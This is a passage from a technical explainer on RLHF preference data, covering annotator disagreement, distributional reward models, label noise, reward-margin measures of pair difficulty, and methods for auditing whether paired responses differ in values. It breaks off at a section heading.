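If a reward model could detect a contested pair, it would give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once with a single majority label per pair and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the response it favoured, which would be 50% if the scores were equal.

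| Annotators' votes | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Agreed on a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Models trained on majority labels from MultiPref give both agreed and diverging pairs a probability close to 80%, or a margin of about 1.3 or 1.4. Training on all the labels includes the dissenting votes, but it lowers confidence about equally on every kind of pair, so diverging pairs still don't stand out. The models do give smaller margins to pairs that annotators agree are ties.

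Language models that act as judges also fail to distinguish pairs that annotators disagree on from pairs they agree on. When Zhang and colleagues gave one the instructions from a popular benchmark, it chose a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. Preference data labelled this way would not show which pairs people disagree on.

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of opinion about each response instead of one score. In the mean-variance version, the reward for response A is a normal distribution, a bell curve with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The difference between two rewards is then also normal:

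r_A − r_B ~ N( μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B )

The correlation ρ accounts for people who judge two similar responses alike. During training, it equals the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to B with the signs reversed. Training adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted share of each label is close to the share of annotators who chose it.

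Unlike a single score, this model can distinguish a pair that most annotators consider tied from one that divides them. Suppose the average difference is 0 for both the kitten names and the dementia pair. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 for the kitten names, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If it is 3 for the dementia pair, the model predicts 13% ties and 31% significant preferences in each direction.

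To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues looked for a small difference in means together with large standard deviations. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random contested pair above a random agreed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small margin as the sign of a contested pair.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
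|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improves AUROC by about 0.16 on MultiPref and 0.17 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, it does so without losing accuracy at predicting individual annotators' choices. Still, an AUROC of 0.615 means the model ranks a contested pair below an uncontested one nearly four times in ten. It could help someone choose which pairs to read first, but it is too weak to count contested pairs in a dataset with only one label per pair.

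The model for 1-to-5 scores did find some interesting prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of user requests. Among the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 had some responses that complied and others that refused. The benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying response every time.

A simpler option is to use the vote shares as training targets (soft labels), as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). This requires at least two judgements of every response, which rules out many public datasets.

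### Noise or real disagreement

The case for keeping split votes assumes that they represent different opinions, but many researchers treat them as mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimated noise rates for public datasets, ranging from 3.58% in the original HelpSteer to 47.77% in SHP, which was built from Reddit votes. The rate is the share of samples that an automatic check flagged. HelpSteer had only one annotator per response, so the check cannot have compared different people's judgments of the same response. Such a method could fail to distinguish a minority opinion from an error.

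Asking the same person to repeat a comparison gives direct evidence of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

Suppose everyone holds the same opinion of a pair but picks the wrong response one time in five. Someone who judges the pair twice will then make the same choice 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time, as in the experiment. Four such people would split on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref. One in five is probably too high, because the experiment also counted a switch to "about the same" as a change, and ten people are a small sample. But random mistakes could clearly produce much of the disagreement in panels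 of four.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no preference to record. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. In PRISM, where participants score responses on a 100-point scale, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

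Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave an identical exchange scores that differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of the cases to the person having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot, which depend on whatever comes to mind at the time. They report that the first kind occurred on generic content such as greetings, and the second mostly on questions about values. That pattern partly results from their method, because they used the content of the exchange to classify each case.

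Their second dataset, PluriHarms, asks people to rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because these annotators also rated prompts as less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. Another possibility is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, in which case the filter removes lenient annotators as well as careless ones.

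Both datasets record scores for single items, and an annotator's scores can drift without changing which response they prefer. Someone in a generous mood may add 20 points to both responses and still favour the same one. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are therefore closer to what preference training uses, though the sample is small.

Zhang and colleagues found errors in only 14% and 24% of the pairs they read where annotators' preferences diverged, and concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste. But reading the pairs can't rule out accidental choices, because two responses nearly always differ in length or layout. A reader looking for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one, even if an annotator clicked the wrong button.

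Patterns across many items are better evidence than a single item of whether disagreement is random. If it were random, the same two annotators would have no reason to side with each other repeatedly. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in labels by item, annotator and combination of annotators. In its case study, annotators' stable personal tendencies and consistent agreement between particular annotators explained more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. The result comes from one labelling project, so the balance could differ in preference data.

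Annotators can also review their own labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the two contradict, and explained each answer. They later read everyone's explanations and marked which ones they accepted. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it. With preference pairs, this method would probably catch the crowdworkers who chose responses with broken links, while people on both sides of the dementia question would probably keep their answers.

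A cheaper test is to ask the same annotator the same question twice. If annotators all shared one opinion and differed only through random slips, two of them would agree with each other as often as one agrees with their own earlier answer. If they agree with themselves much more often than with each other, that suggests a stable difference between them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses repeated questions to check annotators' quality. Its analysis favours them over comparison with an expert, especially when opinion is almost evenly split, because a careful annotator may then have good reason to disagree with the expert.

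Annotators can disagree consistently without having different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions would remove some of this disagreement. Someone torn over the father with dementia might choose the truth on Monday and the comforting story on Thursday, so a changed answer does not always mean that the first was noise. Distinguishing such hesitation from carelessness requires both repeated votes and written reasons, but annotators for the widely used preference datasets are rarely asked to judge the same response twice.

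## Measuring difficulty by a model's margin

Most public datasets have only one label per pair, so they have no vote shares. A model can still score every pair with little compute, and researchers often treat a pair as difficult if its margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is near zero or negative.

### Four measures on one pair

Suppose a dataset contains the pair about the father with dementia, and its only annotator chose the truthful response. The scores in this example are invented.

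The simplest measure of difficulty is the reward-model margin, r_chosen − r_rejected. If a reward model scores the truthful response 2.1 and the comforting one 0.9, the margin is 1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin means a 77% chance that a judge picks the truthful response.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) computed the implicit reward gap using a public DPO-trained model, with its SFT version as the reference. Each model assigns each response a log probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words).

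| Response | Log probability before | Log probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (chosen) | −120 | −114 | +6 |
| Comforting (rejected) | −105 | −108 | −3 |

With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × (6 − (−3)), or 0.9. It is positive even though the trained model is still far more likely to write the comforting response, because the gap measures only what changed during training. Changes can add up over more tokens in long responses, so Qi and colleagues also tried dividing each response's reward by its length.

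An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same pair. If d_m is the margin from model m and there are M models, the mean and standard deviation are

μ = (1/M) Σ d_m

s = √( (1/M) Σ (d_m − μ)² )

Five models with margins of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 1.9 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.74. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. The spread in such an ensemble comes from chance differences in training, not from a range of human opinions.

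The fourth measure is how early in training a model gets the pair right. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the earliest step after which the implicit reward gap stays above 0.4. Suppose the gap is 0.1 at step 100, 0.5 at step 200, 0.3 at step 300, 0.6 at step 400 and 0.9 at step 500. The learned step is 300, because the gap is above 0.4 at step 200 but falls below it again at step 300. Gao and colleagues compute the learned step only for pairs left out of training, since otherwise it would depend on when the model saw each pair.

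Checking every pair after every update takes a lot of compute, so they also use a substitute called validation loss, which is higher for harder pairs. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half, and compute each model's DPO loss on the other half. Three random splits produce six models and three losses per pair. If the dementia pair has gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its losses are 0.34, 0.47 and 0.60, and the average is 0.47.

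These measures have no common scale. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01, which would turn the table's gap of 0.9 into 0.09. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves β out, which would make the gap 9. Studies can therefore be compared only by the order in which they rank pairs.

### How the margin sets the size of an update

Training lowers the loss −log σ(m), where m is the margin. The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the slope of the loss is

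d/dm [ −log σ(m) ] = −(1 − σ(m))

The quantity 1 − σ(m) is the pair's weight, and it sets how hard the pair pushes the model to widen the margin.

| Margin | Weight | Compared with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 20 times |
| −1 | 0.73 | 15 times |
| 0 | 0.50 | 10.5 times |
| 1 | 0.27 | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | the same |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.14 times |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect on training. The size of the update also depends on how sensitive the margin is to the model's parameters and, in DPO, on β.

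Qi and colleagues call pairs with small gaps informative because they have larger weights and higher entropy, which peaks at 1 bit when the model gives each response a 50% chance. Both measures fall as a positive gap grows, but as a gap becomes more negative, the weight rises while the entropy falls. At a gap of −3, the weight is close to its maximum, while the entropy is only 0.28 bits, the same as at 3. Qi and colleagues describe negative gaps as undesirable, yet their ranking starts with the most negative ones, which are pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the label.

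A finished model's margin on a pair also isn't the weight the pair will have in training a new model. In DPO, every pair's margin starts at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 and loses weight as the model learns it.

A large weight also doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything. Suppose 100 near-ties are pairs of kitten names that differ only in length, and the labels favour the shorter name in half of them. Fifty pairs then push the model towards shorter names with a weight of 0.5, and the other fifty push it equally hard towards longer ones. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that nearly tied and inconsistent pairs pull the model in incompatible directions.

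### Margins in public datasets

Djuhera and colleagues scored five datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Size | Pairs with the chosen response ahead | Distribution of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 70–80% | Broad, with large positive margins |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 70–80% | Broad, with large positive margins |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 70–80% | Broad, with large positive margins |
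| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 70–80% | Closer to zero |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Higher than in the others | Both large and small margins |

In the first four datasets, FsfairX's scores contradicted the label on 20% to 30% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so these percentages are not error rates for the labels. FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, so some of the contradictions probably involve prompts it was trained on.

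As a check, Djuhera and colleagues rescored TuluDPO and ORPO with another reward model, Skywork. The overall distributions looked similar, although Skywork produced more extreme margins in both directions. The two models could still have given negative margins to different pairs. If each independently gave negative margins to a quarter of the pairs, only about 6% of pairs would have negative margins from both.

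HelpSteer2's small margins may come from how its pairs are built. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that the dataset has only two responses for almost every prompt, whereas UltraFeedback has four, from which developers can pick the best and the worst. If response quality followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses would differ by 1.13 on average, while the best and worst of four would differ by 2.06. Picking the best and worst of four could therefore nearly double the average margin without changing the prompts or the models that answer them.

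The code dataset shows how much the margin depends on what differs within a pair. Its creator made the rejected responses by inserting bugs into working programs, and such bugs are easy to detect. Djuhera and colleagues found small margins where both programs worked the same way and the chosen one merely had more comments.

For HH-RLHF, the best figures come from the ten-model ensemble of Wang, Zheng and colleagues. The mean margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those same labels. Many other pairs had means just above zero. Three of their examples show the range:

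| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | Remarks that it's a tough question | Gives several study tips | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with planning a running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

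The first label looks like a mistake, and the second pair is a near-tie. The third pair sets privacy against doing what the user asks, but the tradeoff is settled, and the models score the refusal far higher. A pair whose responses differ in values can therefore still have a large margin.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of arena votes called LMSYS. They measured three properties of each dataset, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters:

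- Scale: how much accuracy improves as the training set grows. On RewardBench, more data from the same source often made no difference, and 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF could outperform 140,000 from HH-RLHF.
- Label noise: how much accuracy survives when the researchers reverse some labels at random. With 30% reversed, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 79% of its original accuracy on HH-RLHF, 85% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 93% on UltraFeedback and 95% on LMSYS.
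- Information content: how different the two responses are, according to a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. HH-RLHF had many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback.

Similar wording often goes with a small margin, but "tell him" and "don't tell him" are nearly the same text and give opposite advice.

The noise test shows how wrong labels elsewhere in a dataset can shrink the margin of a correctly labelled pair. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the models mostly kept picking the same winners, but the probabilities they gave those winners moved towards 50%. Suppose 98% of people would choose one response, which implies a margin of 3.9. If 30% of the labels on such pairs are reversed, the share of labels favouring that response falls to 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3, or 69%, and the margin falls to 0.8, although the pair is as easy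 for people as before. Probabilities fell fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with.

Large margins don't guarantee accuracy on other data, either. Pukdee and colleagues trained a separate scoring layer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each. The versions trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had fairly large margins, but they predicted UltraFeedback's labels less accurately than the version trained on Reddit votes from SHP, probably because the first two datasets concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback covers general requests.

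### What a small or negative margin can mean

A low margin has at least three ordinary explanations. The responses may be nearly tied, the label may be wrong, or the model may lack the knowledge or skill to judge the pair. New labels, a second model and an ensemble can help distinguish these explanations. The table shows the expected result of each test and includes a row for contested pairs, which can have any margin.

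| Explanation | Several new human labels | A more capable second model | An ensemble of similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Ties and slight preferences | Small margin | Mean near zero, small spread |
| Wrong label | Most people choose the rejected response | Negative margin | Mean well below zero |
| Model lacks knowledge or skill | Most informed people confirm the label | Positive margin | Low mean, sometimes with a small spread |
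| Contested pair | Strong preferences both ways | Any margin | Any mean and spread |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested their ensemble by having GPT-4 relabel HH-RLHF's validation pairs, which they sorted by mean margin and examined in groups of 500. GPT-4's label matched the original on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of those with the lowest. Most of the original labels in the lowest group therefore look wrong, which is plausible because Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The 54.4% agreement near zero could come from near-ties, contested pairs or an even mix of right and wrong labels, and one new label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these.

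They also reversed the labels of the 20% of training pairs with the lowest margins and trained new reward models on them, and accuracy on the validation set improved. This is further evidence of wrong labels, but it isn't fully independent of the first test, because GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set. If some annotators consistently valued something that GPT-4 did not, their choices would count as mistakes in both tests.

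Gao and colleagues got a different result when they reversed the 40% of labels with the highest validation loss in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small and carefully filtered dataset. Performance did not recover, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main reason those pairs were hard. But reversing that many labels can introduce more errors than it corrects. If 15 of every 100 labels were wrong and all of them were among the hardest 40, reversing all 40 would correct 15 labels and make 25 correct ones wrong. Gao and colleagues did find apparent labelling mistakes when they read the very hardest examples.

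Their other examples show how much a model's difficulties can differ from a person's. In one pair near the point where a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model began to struggle, the prompt asked for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and only the chosen response had the right answer. Anyone with a calculator could label this pair in seconds, and doing so requires no judgment about human values. Another pair near that point required translation from Japanese into Filipino. The easiest pairs contrasted a plain answer with one full of giggling and bouncing.

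A larger model can help identify pairs like the sum. Gao and colleagues compared models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that pairs that were hard for the larger models were usually hard for the smaller ones too. If a pair is hard for a small model but easy for a large one, the small model probably lacks the skill to judge it.

An ensemble is less useful for this purpose when its members are similar. Reward models that differ only in the order of their training data can lack the same knowledge. Ten such models might well have agreed on the fluent wrong answer about US presidential electors in Bai and colleagues' test. The spread of their margins is also hard to interpret on its own. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the spread was largest for pairs with very low or very high mean margins, so a large spread doesn't show that a pair is close. In their example about studying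 for a test, the standard deviation is more than three times that of the running example, but the mean is nearly eight standard deviations below zero.

### How well the measures agree

Measures built from the same kind of model agree closely. Gao and colleagues tracked 300 UltraFeedback pairs across 40 training runs, training each of four models on ten subsets of the data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run. For each model, the correlation between a pair's average learned step and its average validation loss was 0.92 or 0.93. Some of this correlation is expected because both measures depend on the implicit reward gap. Deng and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the implicit margins of Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

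Different kinds of measure agree much less. Deng and colleagues compared implicit margins on UltraFeedback with those of a separate reward model, and found that some pairs had large positive margins on one measure and strongly negative margins on the other. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss. Difficult pairs tended to have lower margins from both GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM, but the three groups overlapped so much that neither margin could predict which group a pair belonged to.

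*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and similarly compared its implicit margins with the differences between GPT-4's scores. The correlation was about 0.30 when DPO used the same target margin for every pair, and rose only to about 0.34 when training used GPT-4's actual score differences as targets. Both versions picked the right winner in 71% to 72% of test pairs, so a model can be fairly good at choosing the better response even when its margin is only weakly correlated with how much better GPT-4 rated it.

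One reason is that binary labels don't record how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the size of the margin then depends on how the model generalises from other comparisons. If every training pair about wine stains favours the list, the loss keeps falling as the margin for lists grows, even if each annotator had only a slight preference.

Implicit and explicit rewards can also differ because of how they are calculated. A reward model only has to tell two responses apart, whereas DPO calculates the reward from the probability that the language model assigns to each response. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) therefore argues that the quality of the implicit reward depends on how well the language model can generate text.

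Two conventional reward models can also disagree. When developers sample several new responses to a prompt, they often use a reward model to pick the two with the highest and lowest scores. Deng and colleagues found that a second reward model, with a similar score on RewardBench, gave many of these pairs ambiguous margins.

Their solution is to convert each margin to a probability that the label is right and combine the probabilities. With two sources, the formula is

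P = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8 combine to 0.94, while 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.79, so a low second probability lowers a pair's rank. The formula assumes that the sources make independent errors. Two implicit margins from similar Llama models would break that assumption, and the formula would count much of the same evidence twice.

Qi and colleagues found that three different pairs of models were about equally good at selecting training data, and inferred that the pairs rank difficulty similarly. This evidence is indirect, because different selections can produce equally good reward models.

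### Margins and human disagreement

Reward models do not reliably give small margins to pairs that people call tied, so selecting pairs by small margin can miss near-ties. Zhang and colleagues tested two large public reward models on MultiPref. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them called a tie, which correspond to margins of roughly 1.7 and 1.2. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model separated the two groups better, with average margins of 7.33 and 3.48, but it still did not score tied responses as equals.

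The problem can be worse with DPO. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trained models only on pairs of Chinese-to-English translations with a clear winner. On new pairs that were tied by design, the models nearly always gave one translation a probability of winning close to 100%. Margins on the tied pairs had a standard deviation of about 9, compared with about 12 on clear pairs. A search for margins near zero would have missed most of these ties.

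Margins are no better at finding contested pairs, because ordinary reward models are about as confident on them as on pairs where annotators agree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds on Zhang and colleagues' idea of predicting a spread of opinion, using four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It also relies on several judgements of each comparison.

When a dataset has only one label per pair, low margins help identify labels to check and skills a model lacks. Someone looking for choices between values should sample pairs from the whole range of margins, including the top, where the refusal to give out a singer's address had a margin of 9.16.

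## Checking whether the two responses differ in values

Vote shares and margins show how people voted on a pair, but not how the two responses differ. That requires comparing the responses themselves, and it makes sense to do so before reading the labels. If both responses express the same value, no label can reveal a preference about it. Suppose both answers about the father with dementia advise telling him the truth, one in a list and the other in a paragraph. Even a thousand votes on this pair would show which layout people prefer, but not how they weigh honesty against kindness.

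*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) defines a dataset's *measurable preferences* as the consistent differences between its responses. Its *expressed preferences* are the differences that also predict which response people chose. Finding measurable preferences requires no labels, so developers can run this check before paying anyone to judge the responses.

### Counting values in single texts

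An earlier audit examined the values in each text separately. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of values from 120 scholarly articles, mostly in philosophy. Five researchers applied the categories by hand to 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to assign one category to each of the dataset's 338,704 texts, half of them chosen and half rejected. People who checked 500 of the model's labels agreed with 84% of them.

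| Category | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Wisdom and knowledge also came first in two other datasets, accounting for 78% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and 67% of a set of instructions that GPT-4 had answered. Justice and rights came last in every dataset.

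HH-RLHF could contain value contrasts even though its chosen and rejected columns are almost identical. If 100 pairs each set an honest response against a kind one, and annotators chose the honest response in 50 of them, both columns would contain 50 honest and 50 kind responses. The columns would match just as well if the two responses in every pair expressed the same value.

The categories also describe the user's request as much as the reply. Obi and colleagues classify a question about where to get a flu vaccination as information seeking, and one about which branch of the military is largest as wisdom and knowledge. Two competing answers to either question would normally get the same category. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected texts both repeat the whole conversation and differ only in the last reply. RoBERTa's input was limited to 128 tokens, or about 100 words. If the text was cut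 off after that point, as is usual, the input left out the differing replies in longer conversations.

Comparing the two labels within each pair would come closer to counting value contrasts, but classification errors would inflate the count. If each label is right 84% of the time and errors are independent, about 29% of pairs have at least one wrong label, and many of those would look like value contrasts. The true figure is probably lower, because nearly identical texts will often get the same wrong label.

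### Measuring the distance between stances

Bhatia and colleagues did compare the responses within each pair, by the position each takes on a public controversy. They started with 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. To find related entries in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, they turned every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept entries whose similarity to one of the questions was at least 0.5 out of a maximum of 1.

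GPT-4o then judged whether each response supported the topic, was neutral or opposed it. Its probabilities for these three answers form a stance distribution (s, n, o). The distance between responses A and B is

d = √( (s_A − s_B)² + (n_A − n_B)² + (o_A − o_B)² )

The distance ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to √2 (about 1.41), when one puts all its probability on support and the other puts all of it on opposition. Three invented pairs of responses about immigration show how the distance varies.

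| Responses | Stance of A | Stance of B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cautious summaries | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.07 |
| A cautious summary and a case for immigration | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.03 |
| A case for immigration and a case against | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 1.24 |

In both datasets, the distance was very small for most of the retrieved pairs. Bhatia and colleagues show this in histograms but don't give an exact percentage. They report that the responses differed mainly in length, tone and writing style, which they say is why training on either dataset barely changed their models' stances. Many distances were large in a set of pairs the researchers had generated to take opposite sides, so the measure does detect contrasts when they exist.

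A small distance doesn't rule out a value contrast, though. Two responses can both support action on climate change, one out of duty to future generations and the other because it creates jobs. A flat refusal and a balanced summary both count as neutral. Some retrieved prompts may also be factual, such as a question about the current rate of immigration, and these would add small distances that aren't evidence about value-laden prompts. If the search retrieved the dementia pair under "family and relationship values", GPT-4o would probably classify both answers as supporting such values. The histograms are good evidence that few pairs in these datasets take opposite sides on public controversies, but they would miss most subtler value conflicts.

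### Finding differences without a list of values

Movva and colleagues don't choose topics or values in advance. They first turn each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result contains information about how the responses differ, but a person can't read it directly.

The next step makes it readable with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few reusable parts. In simplified form,

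e_A − e_B ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_32 d_32

Here e_A and e_B are the two embeddings. Each d is a direction the network learns from the whole dataset, and each z is a feature value that measures how far this pair differs in that direction. The network sets most z values to zero, leaving about four active features per pair. A positive value means response A shows the feature more, and a negative value means B does. For the wine stain pair, one active feature might represent lists instead of prose, while a feature about refusals would be zero.

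To describe each numbered feature in words, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, the smaller GPT-5-mini reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers keep the candidate whose marks correlate best with the feature values, and discard the feature if that correlation could be due to chance. On average, they keep about 20 of the 32 features. The average correlation is only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough guides, and the researchers advise reading the pairs they are based on.

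The labels come in only at the last step, a separate regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β z + γ ℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count. Including it keeps a general preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for something else. The fitted numbers are α, β and γ. A positive β means people tend to choose the response with more of the feature.

The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is A's win rate when A shows the feature more minus A's win rate when B shows it more, at equal length. Because the order of the responses is random, a change of −31 points means that the response with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%, not that a response's win rate falls from 50% to 19%.

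Written explanations from Community Alignment's annotators provide an independent check because the method never uses them. An AI judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The features also predict the labels fairly well. On average across the datasets, their improvement over guessing is 67% of a trained reward model's, but this share ranges from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, which suggests that the HH-RLHF feature list is missing much of what drives the labels.

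### What the pairs in each dataset differ in

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: five from the earlier list, Reddit comments from SHP, and the preference data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model. The table shows some of the features. "Active" is the share of pairs in which the feature is not zero.

| Dataset | What one response does more than the other | Active | Change in win rate |
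|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | 23% | +44 points |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 20% | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | 16% | −48 |
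| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | 27% | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | 15% | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | 10% | +7 |

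PRISM and Community Alignment are the most useful to compare, because both asked people to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 models wrote responses independently, and the responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. On abortion, for example, one response gives substantive information and the other declines to. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in content, such as tradition, social justice, or luxury versus a small budget. Asking about values was evidently not enough on its own to produce responses that differ in values.

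The percentages help rank the differences within a dataset, but adding up the value-related ones does not give the share of pairs that contrast in values. About four of 32 features are active per pair, so a feature is active in an eighth of pairs on average, whatever the dataset contains. The cut-off for "active" can also be generous. An AI judge looking for explicit refusals in LMArena found them in 8.8% of pairs, about half the 16% in the table. Counting value contrasts still requires someone to judge individual pairs.

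The percentages also don't cover much of the original data. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness may largely determine those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. If such prompts made up 40% of a dataset, a feature active in 16% of the remaining pairs would cover less than 10% of the whole. The method therefore can't show how many pairs merely compare a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers also removed conversations in languages other than English, which matters for Community Alignment because its annotators were in five countries.

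Another limit is that the autoencoder takes only the responses as input. Including the prompt made little difference to predictions on average, but it helped on HH-RLHF, where the request largely determines whether a refusal is a good answer.

### What the labels favour

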